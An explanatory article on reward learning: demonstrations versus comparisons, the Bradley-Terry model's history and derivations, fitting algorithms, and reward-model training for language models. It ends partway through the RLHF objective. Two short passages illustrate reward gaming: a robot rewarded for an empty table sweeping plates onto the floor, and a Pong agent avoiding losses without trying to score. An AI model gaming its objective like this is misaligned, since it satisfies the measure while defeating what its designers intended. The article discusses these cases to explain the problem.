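# Learning reward functions from demonstrations and pairwise comparisons: methods, the Bradley-Terry model and its assumptions

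## Reward functions and the two kinds of feedback

A reward function assigns a number to a state, an action or a whole course of behaviour, with higher numbers for better ones. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, engineers train the system to collect as much reward as it can, so they use the reward function to specify what they want. Reward learning means inferring that function from human feedback instead of writing it by hand. The two main kinds of feedback are demonstrations, in which people show the behaviour they want, and comparisons, in which they pick the better of two behaviours.

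At every moment the system is in some state, such as the position of a robot's joints and of the objects around it, and takes some action. A trajectory is the complete sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its return:

$$R(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\xi$ is the trajectory, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r$ is the reward function. The sum is a convenience, because a trajectory's score need not break down into steps, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) points out. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick its next action from what it observes. Training changes the policy, and the reward function determines which of two policies is better.

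The reward function for chess can be written in one line, with a point for a win and nothing for a loss. Household tasks are harder, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of camera pixels and joint angles. An engineer can write a simpler rule that roughly tracks the goal, but training favours whatever behaviour scores well under that rule, so a robot rewarded for an empty table top may sweep the plates onto the floor.

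Most people can recognise a clean table, and many can clean one, but they cannot score everything the robot does, because modern systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. A learned reward function does this scoring instead. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its surroundings, and the learned function scored the rest.

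### What the person does, and what it costs

A person can demonstrate a task to a robot arm either by moving the arm by hand or by steering it remotely. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), fifteen people used a keyboard to steer an arm that could move in seven independent ways. They had to bring its gripper to a target while keeping the arm low and clear of a block. Many struggled, and one reported "a hard time controlling the robot".

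For a comparison, the robot carries out two motions and the person chooses one. This takes no skill at the keyboard, but the software needed about 45 seconds to produce each question, and several participants complained about the wait. One also found it hard to work out how the two motions were supposed to differ. Participants did not rate a session with one demonstration and fifteen comparisons as significantly easier than a session with five demonstrations.

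In a video game, a demonstration is a recording of a person playing, and a comparison is a choice between two short clips of the system's own play. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors clips of one to two seconds from Atari games and simulated robots. The contractors, who had only a one- or two-sentence description of each task, could pick one clip, call the two equal or decline to compare them. They took three to five seconds per answer on average, and each experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. Comparisons also work for machines that people can hardly control, such as a robot with many joints and a body very different from a human's.

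For a language model, the trajectory is the text it produces in response to a prompt, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A demonstration is a response that a person writes. A comparison is a person's choice between two responses, usually both from the model. Writing a good answer to a question about tax law takes someone who knows tax law and has time to write it. Choosing between two finished answers is usually quicker, though the reader has to read both and may need to look things up to find the mistake in the more fluent one. When a prompt calls for a single line, writing and choosing take about the same effort.

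### How much each kind of feedback carries

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two trajectories can carry at most one bit, as Bıyık and colleagues note, and it carries less if the answer was easy to predict. Adding a third option, "about equal", raises the maximum to roughly 1.6 bits. At three to five seconds an answer, a person working for an hour without breaks would give 720 to 1,200 answers, and at most about as many bits. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues put the yield at a few hundred bits per person per hour in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

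The second weakness they describe is that people can compare only what the system already does. If it acts almost at random early in training, its clips are much alike, and a person can convey very little by comparing them.

A demonstration contains an action for every state visited, and each action is evidence about what the demonstrator wanted. It can also include parts of the task that a beginner would take a very long time to reach by accident. However, some of the detail reflects a slow reaction or an awkward keyboard rather than the reward.

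Demonstrations also depend on the demonstrator's skill. A person has to know how to do a task to demonstrate it, but only has to judge the outcomes to compare them. Ibarz and colleagues observe that a system that copies its demonstrator cannot do much better than the demonstrator. A system that infers a reward from the demonstration and optimizes it could in principle do better, if it can separate the person's aim from their mistakes. Weak demonstrations can hurt performance. In the driving game Enduro, agents that learned from both demonstrations and comparisons did worse than those that learned from comparisons alone, which Ibarz and colleagues attribute to their expert's relatively poor play.

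### When people want something other than what they demonstrate

Even a competent demonstration can mislead, because people do not always want a machine to act as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with fifteen students in a driving simulator. The students first drove, then returned for a later session as passengers in simulated self-driving cars with four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without their knowing it, their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the expressway recordings so that participants would not recognise their own steering. They measured how defensive each style was using quantities such as the distance to the car ahead, the point where the driver began to brake and the speed in turns.

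Overall, the passengers preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012). But on each task, 80 to 93% of them chose the style they believed was closest to their own, and 46 to 67% failed to identify the style that actually was closest. The correlation between the style they preferred and the style they believed was theirs was 0.86, while the correlation between the style they believed was theirs and their actual driving was only 0.40.

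The evidence is fairly thin. The simulator gave no sensation of movement, which may have distorted the passengers' sense of speed, and it offered only four driving styles. The preference for more defensive driving was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one of the others the average preference was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. The overall test also pooled about sixty observations from the same fifteen people, so it probably overstates how certain the result is. A larger survey of 352 people at Florida Atlantic University found that most prefer a car that drives like a less aggressive version of themselves (Insurance Journal, *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of*, 2021). However, that survey asked people to describe their own driving, which the students in the simulator did badly.

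The size of the gap is uncertain, but any such gap is a problem for inference from demonstrations alone. A method that assumes people drive the way they want to be driven will produce a car that is too aggressive, and more recorded driving will not correct this. Comparisons avoid this error because the passenger judges the ride itself.

### From feedback to probabilities

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop. It can take one of four routes, and two features describe each route: its speed, and its clearance, meaning how much room it leaves between the cup and the laptop. Route A is fast and passes close to the laptop, with features (1, 0). Route B is slow and wide, at (0, 1). Route C is a compromise at (0.6, 0.6), and route D, at (0, 0), is both slow and close. The return of a route is the weighted sum of its features:

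$$R_w(\xi) = w_{\text{speed}} \times \text{speed} + w_{\text{clearance}} \times \text{clearance}$$

Weighted sums of this kind are standard in robotics, and Bıyık and colleagues use one too. With a weighted sum, only a few weights are unknown, rather than a whole function. Suppose there are only three candidates for what the robot's owner wants: "speed", with weights (2, 0); "balanced", with (1, 1); and "caution", with (0, 2).

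| Route | Features (speed, clearance) | Return under "speed" | Return under "balanced" | Return under "caution" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prior is the probability that each candidate has before any feedback comes in. Here all three start out equal:

$$P(\text{speed}) = P(\text{balanced}) = P(\text{caution}) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

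To learn from the owner's behaviour one also needs a model of how that behaviour depends on the weights. It would be simplest to assume that the owner always picks the best option, but then a single slip would rule out the true weights for good. The usual assumption is Boltzmann-rational choice, under which better options are more likely and worse ones remain possible. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it, simplified to options that are themselves trajectories, the probability of choosing option $c$ from a choice set $\mathcal{C}$ is

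$$P(c \mid w, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta R_w(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta R_w(c'))}$$

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient β measures how strongly choices follow reward. For example, at β = 0 an owner with "balanced" weights chooses randomly among the four routes, taking each 25% of the time. At β = 1 the owner takes C 34% of the time, A and B 28% each, and D 10%. At β = 10 the owner takes C 79% of the time, A and B about 11% each, and D almost never. The model therefore predicts that mistakes are common when options have nearly equal reward and rare when they would lose a lot of reward.

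Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for the exponential form. Suppose one knows only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. The distribution that assumes nothing further about the person (the one with maximum entropy) is the Boltzmann distribution, and a wider margin corresponds to a lower β. They also show that the same formula covers both kinds of feedback. In a comparison, the choice set contains the two trajectories shown, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. In a demonstration, the choice set contains every trajectory the person could have produced. The formula leaves out systematic error, so no value of β describes somebody who drives aggressively but wants to be driven gently.

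The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability that those weights give to the feedback the person actually provided. If each answer depends only on the weights and on the options at hand, the likelihood of a whole data set $D$ is a product over the individual choices:

$$P(D \mid w) = \prod_i P(c_i \mid w, \mathcal{C}_i)$$

The posterior is the probability of each candidate after the feedback. Bayes' rule obtains it by multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the candidates' probabilities again sum to one:

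$$P(w \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(D \mid w')\,P(w')}$$

The arithmetic is easiest when β is very large, which means the owner almost never makes a mistake. This owner is certain to choose route A under the "speed" weights and route B under the "caution" weights. Under the "balanced" weights, both routes have a return of 1, so the owner is equally likely to choose either. If the owner chooses A, the probability of "caution" falls to zero, "speed" rises to two thirds and "balanced" stays at one third.

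If the owner gives a demonstration instead, one is enough to identify the right set of weights, because the three sets lead to three different routes, A, C and B. Telling three equally likely candidates apart takes about 1.6 bits, which is more than a single choice between two routes can supply. A clumsier owner has a lower β, so a demonstration of C could also be a failed attempt at A.

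## The Bradley-Terry model: from pairwise choices to scores

When a person chooses between only two items, the denominator of the Boltzmann formula has two terms. Let $s_i$ be the score of item $i$, which for a robot's route is its return multiplied by β, and let $\pi_i = e^{s_i}$ be its strength. The probability that the person prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is then

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

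This is the ratio form of the Bradley-Terry model. Dividing the top and bottom by $\pi_i$ gives the logistic form:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the two scores are equal. The odds of a preference are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite preference, so odds of 3 mean 75%. In this model the odds equal $\pi_i / \pi_j$, and their logarithm is the gap between the scores:

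$$\ln \frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}} = s_i - s_j$$

For example, suppose the coffee robot's owner has "balanced" weights and β = 1, so route C scores 1.2 and route D scores 0. The odds of choosing C over D are $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, so the owner picks C 77% of the time. Route A scores 1, so the owner picks C over A only 55% of the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives the same logistic form for the standard reward model in language-model training, where a neural network computes the scores.

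### From handwriting and chess to a theory of choice

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer who compares the same two items several times does not always pick the same one. Thurstone used the proportion of times each item was picked to measure how far apart the two items are.

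Two years later the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo arrived at the ratio formula while working on chess tournaments, in a paper translated into English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001). In the tournaments of his day, each player met every other player the same number of times, and the number of games won decided the ranking. Win totals are misleading if some players face weaker opponents than others. Glickman (2013), in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*, explains that Zermelo handled such unbalanced tournaments by maximum likelihood, finding the player strengths that make the actual results most probable.

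Statisticians overlooked Zermelo's paper until the mid-1960s, according to *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* (David and Edwards, 2001). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had found the formula independently in 1952, and it was named after them. They also advised comparing items by the logarithms of their strengths, which lie on a linear scale. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000) describes this as an insight that Zermelo missed. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from an axiom about choice, so some authors call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

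### Two derivations

Luce's choice axiom concerns what happens when some of the options drop out. Let $P_T(i)$ be the probability that a person picks item $i$ from a full set $T$, and let $S$ be a smaller set within $T$. The axiom is

$$P_S(i) = \frac{P_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} P_T(k)}$$

Removing options therefore scales up the remaining probabilities but keeps their ratios the same. If $S$ contains just $i$ and $j$, and we call $P_T(i)$ the strength $\pi_i$, the right-hand side becomes $\pi_i / (\pi_i + \pi_j)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. In the coffee example, the "balanced" owner with β = 1 picks C 34% of the time and D 10% when all four routes are available. If only those two remain, the axiom gives C a probability of 34/(34 + 10), or 77%, as before.

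Luce supported the axiom by imagining a person who first picks a subset of the options and then an item from it. He argued that, for a simple decision, the choice of subset should not alter the final probabilities. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) report in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that he was less confident about complex choices, where people may first sort the options into categories.

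The other derivation starts from noisy perception. Each time a person looks at item $i$, they perceive a value $u_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is fresh, independent noise, and they prefer the item with the higher perceived value. Suppose the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, under which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The probability that $u_i$ falls below $x$ is then

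$$F_i(x) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x - s_i)}\right) = \exp\left(-\pi_i e^{-x}\right)$$

Item $i$ wins if $u_i$ lands at some value $x$ and $u_j$ lands below it. Adding up over all values of $x$ gives

$$p_{ij} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} F_j(x)\, F_i'(x)\, dx = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \pi_i e^{-x} \exp\left(-(\pi_i + \pi_j) e^{-x}\right) dx$$

The second integrand is $\pi_i/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$ times the derivative of $\exp(-(\pi_i + \pi_j)e^{-x})$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from $-\infty$ to $\infty$. The integral therefore equals $\pi_i/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$.

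Thurstone assumed normal noise instead. In his general law each item has its own spread, $\tau_i$, because some items are more ambiguous than others, and the noise on the two items may have a correlation $r$:

$$p_{ij} = \Phi\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sqrt{\tau_i^2 + \tau_j^2 - 2 r \tau_i \tau_j}}\right)$$

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. This version has too many unknowns to fit without further assumptions. In the simplest case, Thurstone's Case V, all the spreads are equal and the correlation is zero, so the denominator is $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$. The Bradley-Terry model makes the same simplification, since its noise has the same spread for every item.

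Either kind of noise can be justified psychologically. A sensation tends towards a normal distribution if it is the average of many small stimuli, and towards a Gumbel distribution if it is the largest of them, at least for many kinds of stimuli, including normally distributed ones. Hamilton and colleagues trace this argument to work by Thompson and Singh in 1967. Nobody can observe the stimuli directly, so the argument makes the Gumbel assumption plausible but doesn't test it.

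### A worked example

Suppose people judge three written answers to the same question, A, B and C, by comparing A with B and B with C, but never A with C. They prefer A to B in 30 of 40 comparisons, which gives odds of 30 to 10, or 3. They prefer B to C in 20 of 30, which gives odds of 20 to 10, or 2.

The model still gives a probability for that pair. The score gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Each gap is the logarithm of the odds, so adding the gaps multiplies the odds. The odds that A beats C are therefore 3 × 2 = 6, a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. Only the gaps between scores matter, so we can set C's score to 0. B's score is then ln 2, about 0.69, and A's is ln 6, about 1.79. The strengths of A, B and C are 6, 2 and 1.

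The multiplication of odds is a strong assumption. I. J. Good showed in 1955 that the Bradley-Terry formula follows if the odds multiply in this way for every three items and each item has a single number for its strength.

Thurstone's Case V gives almost the same prediction here, 86.5% against the Bradley-Terry model's 85.7%. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data very similarly. They differ more on lopsided pairs. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that C will beat A about once in 360 comparisons, while Thurstone's predicts about once in 2,000. Telling which prediction was right would take thousands of direct comparisons of A with C.

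### Fitting the scores

With only two pairs, the scores can match both sets of results exactly. If people had also compared A with C and preferred A in only 6 out of 10, no set of scores would reproduce all three results, and the fit would have to be a compromise. Maximum likelihood picks the compromise. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times that item $i$ beat item $j$, and $n_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$ the number of times people compared them. Taking the logarithm of the likelihood turns the product over answers into a sum:

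$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \ln \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

To find the maximum, we need to know how this log-likelihood changes when one score changes. The derivative of $\ln \sigma(x)$ is $1 - \sigma(x)$. A win of $i$ over $j$ therefore contributes $1 - p_{ij}$ to the derivative with respect to $s_i$, and a loss contributes $-p_{ij}$. Adding the wins and losses together gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = \sum_j \left( w_{ij} - n_{ij}\, p_{ij} \right)$$

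which is the number of comparisons that item $i$ won minus the number it should have won according to the current scores. If all three scores start at 0, the model expects A to win 20 comparisons, B to win 35 and C to win 15. They actually won 30, 30 and 10. The gradient is therefore +10 for A and −5 for both B and C, so A should go up and the others down. At the final scores of ln 6, ln 2 and 0, the expected wins are 30, 30 and 10, and the gradient is zero.

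The fit therefore depends only on each item's total wins and on how often people compared each pair. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results would leave the scores unchanged. Hamilton and colleagues also describe the reverse derivation, which starts by requiring every item's expected wins to equal its actual wins. Of the probabilities that meet this requirement, those that assume as little as possible beyond it (those with maximum entropy) give the Bradley-Terry model.

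Setting the gradient to zero and writing it in terms of strengths leads to Zermelo's iterative algorithm, in which each strength is replaced by

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j n_{ij} / (\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

To run the rule by hand, we set all three strengths to 1 and update them in turn, using each new value as soon as we have it. A's strength becomes 30 / (40/2) = 1.5, B's becomes 30 / (40/2.5 + 30/2) = 0.968, and C's becomes 10 / (30/1.968) = 0.656. In the second round, A moves to 1.851, B to 0.918 and C to 0.525. Dividing each strength by C's makes the progress easier to see.

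| Strengths relative to C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zermelo's rule, round 1 | 2.29 | 1.48 | 1 |
| Zermelo's rule, round 2 | 3.53 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Newman's rule, round 1 | 4.29 | 2 | 1 |
| Newman's rule, round 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The faster rule in the table comes from Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, who rearranged the same equation. In terms of the probabilities $p_{ij}$ that the current strengths imply, his rule is

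$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, p_{ji}}{\sum_j w_{ji}\, p_{ij}}$$

Newman's rule reaches the exact answer in two rounds here because the three items form a simple chain. Larger problems take more rounds. With 1,000 simulated players and 50,000 games, it needed 12 rounds on average, against 1,270 for Zermelo's rule. On real data without ties, the speed-up ranged from 3.4 times, for plays in American football, to 41 times, for judgments of which of two photographed people was older.

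Both rules lead to the same answer from any starting point, provided a finite maximum exists. The log-likelihood is concave in the scores, so it has only one peak and an algorithm can't get stuck on a lower one. Any standard optimizer therefore works, including gradient ascent, which moves each score in the direction of its gradient. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) shows that Zermelo's rule converges at essentially the same rate as a gradient method.

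### Unanimous answers

Suppose ten people compare only A and B, and all of them prefer A. The likelihood of their answers is $\sigma(s_A - s_B)^{10}$, which is 0.28 when the gap $s_A - s_B$ is 2, 0.83 when it is 4, and 0.98 when it is 6. A wider gap always fits better, so no finite gap is best, and an optimizer will keep pushing the scores apart for as long as it runs.

The same thing can happen to a whole group of items if it wins every comparison against the rest. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives the exact condition for a finite maximum, which Lester Ford published in 1957. However the items are divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Equivalently, if an arrow is drawn from the winner to the loser of every comparison, there must be a path along the arrows from every item to every other. The condition also fails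 if there are no comparisons between the two groups, because the data then contain no information about the gap between their scores.

Failures are common. When Hunter fitted a model to the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, he had to leave out four of the 87 drivers because they had finished last in every race they entered. The problem is more severe for language models, where a response may appear in just one comparison. If every response had its own free score, each of those comparisons would be unanimous, and the estimated gap between its two scores would be infinite. The scores have to share parameters, such as the feature weights in the coffee example, before we can learn anything about one comparison from another.

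A prior on the scores keeps them finite. Newman recommends a logistic prior, which treats every probability of beating an average item as equally likely before any data arrive. This is equivalent to adding two fictitious comparisons for each item, one win and one loss against an opponent of strength 1, so no item has a perfect record. For the ten unanimous answers, the best gap becomes about 2.8, so A beats B with a probability of 94%. With 100 such answers, the gap would be 4.8 and the probability 99.2%.

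These numbers depend on the prior, since an infinite gap would fit the answers best without it. Another common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores, which is equivalent to using a normal prior and would give different gaps. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), an overview of a package for the statistical language R, lists a fitting method that corrects the leading bias in the maximum-likelihood estimates. With any of these remedies, a large estimated gap based on unanimous answers is weak evidence of the gap's true size, though it may be good evidence of which item is better.

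### Which comparisons narrow the uncertainty most

The precision of a fitted gap depends on how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak. Each comparison of $i$ with $j$ adds $p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})$ to the curvature, a quantity known as the Fisher information. It is largest, at 0.25, when the two items are evenly matched. It falls to 0.19 when one wins 75% of the time and to 0.01 when one wins 99% of the time. After $n$ comparisons of a single pair, the standard error of the gap is approximately

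$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\, p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})}}$$

Thurstone pointed out in 1927 that observed proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable guides to the distance between two items. A comparison of the closer pair (0.55) gives 25 times as much information about that distance under the Bradley-Terry model, and about nine times as much under Thurstone's own weighting.

In the worked example, the standard error is 0.37 for the gap between A and B and 0.39 for the gap between B and C. The variances add along the chain, so the standard error for the gap between A and C is 0.53. Even after 70 comparisons, the 95% interval for the predicted 86% probability that A beats C runs from about 68% to 94%.

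Suppose we can make ten more comparisons and want to estimate the gap between A and C more precisely. Comparing A with B would reduce the standard error of the estimated gap from 0.53 to 0.51, and comparing B with C would reduce it to 0.50. Comparing A with C directly would reduce it to 0.46. The outcomes of these direct comparisons are more predictable than those of the other pairs, but they measure the whole gap rather than part of it.

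When two items are further apart, their score difference can be estimated more precisely by comparing each with an item in between. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, then under the model A beats C nearly 99% of the time. Forty direct comparisons of A with C would estimate their score difference with a standard error of 1.4, while splitting the same forty equally between the two closer pairs would reduce it to 1.05.

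All these standard errors are large-sample approximations. Hunter warns against reading them as the true spread of the estimates, because there is always some chance that an item wins or loses every comparison and its estimate becomes infinite.

### Rankings and ties

A person who sees several items at once can rank them instead of picking one. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on, and each choice follows Luce's axiom. For three items the probability of the order $i, j, k$ is

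$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \pi_k} \times \frac{\pi_j}{\pi_j + \pi_k}$$

If A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C has a probability of 6/9 × 2/3, or 44%, while the reverse order has a probability of less than 3%. The probabilities of the three orders in which A comes above C add up to 6/7, which matches the pairwise prediction. Hunter proves that this agreement holds for any number of items, so the same fit can combine rankings of different lengths. However, entering a ranking of three items as three independent comparisons would overstate the evidence, because independent answers can form a cycle and a ranking cannot.

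Hunter fitted such a model to 36 races and 83 drivers, after removing four drivers who always came last. The highest score, 4.15 (standard error 1.57), went to a driver who had entered one race and finished fourth. A driver who had entered all 36 and finished twelfth on average scored 2.08 (standard error 1.05). The top score is therefore much less certain than its rank suggests. Fitting the scores took 26 rounds and about 0.22 million arithmetic operations with an extended version of Zermelo's algorithm, and 14.5 million operations with a variant of Newton's method, which inverts a large matrix at every step. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends Newman's faster rule to rankings and reports that it needs 5 to 400 times fewer rounds than the Zermelo version, depending on the data.

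Ties need a further extension, because the basic formula leaves no probability for "about equal". Zermelo counted a draw as half a win for each player. This is simple and still common, but it gives no way to predict how often ties will occur. Two later models do. In the one that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, the judge perceives the gap between two scores with some error and declares a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold, $\ln \theta$. The probability that $i$ wins is then

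$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \theta \pi_j}$$

and the tie takes whatever probability the two wins leave over. In the model that Davidson published in 1970, the tie has a strength of its own, proportional to $g = \sqrt{\pi_i \pi_j}$, the geometric mean of the two items' strengths:

$$P(i \text{ ties } j) = \frac{2\nu g}{\pi_i + \pi_j + 2\nu g}$$

The parameter ν is the odds of a tie between two evenly matched items. With θ = 2 in the first model and ν = 0.5 in the second, both models give evenly matched items a one-in-three chance of a tie. They still give different probabilities for the outcome of a comparison between A and C, whose strengths are 6 and 1.

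| Model | A preferred | About equal | C preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (no ties) | 86% | – | 14% |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| Davidson, ν = 0.5 | 63% | 26% | 11% |

Among the answers that are not ties, Davidson's model keeps the odds of A over C at 6, while the Rao-Kupper model raises them to almost 10. Ties become rare more slowly in Davidson's model as the gap between two scores widens. Davidson's model will therefore fit better if people still answer "about equal" for pairs with a clear favourite, and the Rao-Kupper model will fit better if they give that answer only when they cannot see a difference.

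## Training a reward model on comparisons

A table with one score per item works when each item is compared many times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of a public arena for language models, where people compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, so each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. A training set for a language model usually has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, while estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A table also has no score for a response that nobody has compared yet.

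A reward model avoids both problems by computing the score from the content of the item. Engineers first sample pairs of trajectories, usually from the current policy, and people choose the better one in each pair. A neural network with parameters θ replaces the table. Given a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, it outputs a score $r_\theta(x, y)$. Training adjusts θ until the scores fit the choices, and the engineers check the network on held-out comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning trains a policy to produce responses that score well.

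### The loss for one pair

Let $y_w$ be the response the person preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $\Delta = r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)$ the gap between their scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the person's choice:

$$L = -\ln \sigma(\Delta)$$

Its derivative with respect to the gap is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$, so the gradient with respect to the network's parameters is

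$$\nabla_\theta L = -\sigma(-\Delta)\left[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x, y_w) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x, y_l)\right]$$

Each training step therefore raises the score of the preferred response and lowers the other, with a force of $\sigma(-\Delta)$.

| Gap Δ | Predicted probability of the person's choice | Loss | Force σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |

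The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is about seven times as large for a pair that the network ranks wrongly by two points as for a pair that it ranks correctly by two points. The middle row gives a benchmark for new comparisons, since a network with an average loss above 0.69 predicts them worse than if it gave each option a 50% probability.

In the coffee example, the "network" is the two weights. Suppose both start at 0 and the owner prefers route C to route D, where C's features minus D's are (0.6, 0.6). A step of size 1 adds 0.5 × (0.6, 0.6) to the weights, making them (0.3, 0.3). Routes A and B now score 0.3 each, although the owner has not compared either of them. This linear version is logistic regression on the difference between the two items' features, an approach Sun and colleagues trace to Springall in 1973.

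Since only the gaps matter, engineers fix the zero point afterwards, for example by shifting the scores so that human-written responses average 0.

### Video clips and simulated robots

Earlier researchers had learned rewards from preferences on small problems with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues extended this to neural networks, and later work on language models builds on their version. Their network assigned a reward to each time step, and a clip's score was the sum of these rewards. If a contractor called two clips equal, the loss used a target probability of one half for each.

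They changed the Bradley-Terry formula in one respect. It implies that people almost never make a mistake when the gap is large, but a tired contractor can press the wrong key on any pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the answer was random:

$$P(\text{first clip preferred}) = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$$

Allowing for random answers caps every prediction at 95% and makes mistaken answers distort the scores less. When an answer contradicts a score gap of 10, the gradient of the loss with respect to that gap is close to its maximum size of 1 under the plain formula, but less than 0.001 with the allowance.

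They also trained an ensemble of three networks, each on a random resample of the comparisons, and averaged the networks' normalised outputs. Each network had its own validation set, and the researchers adjusted a penalty on large parameters to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show people, picking those on which the networks disagreed most, but this made performance worse on some tasks.

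On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human answers per task brought performance close to that of reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful to just as useful as answers computed from the true reward. On one task they worked better than the computed answers, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. The seven Atari games were harder and took 5,500 human answers each. The system outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so differences between tasks may partly be luck.

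When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy later reached situations that the comparisons did not cover. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to very long rallies. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this. It was also affordable, since about 5,000 answers cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing cost about $25.

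### The recipe for language models

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They started from a language model already trained on human-written summaries and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The reward model therefore began with a good deal of knowledge about language and had to learn only which summaries people prefer. It gave a reward only for the complete summary, not for each step in writing it.

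The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches instead of continuously. They trained the labelers and monitored their answers, because labelers in an earlier project had rewarded qualities that the researchers did not want. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000, which is three doublings, adds only about three points.

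The policy also started as a copy of the model trained on human-written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) on the score minus a penalty:

$$R(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

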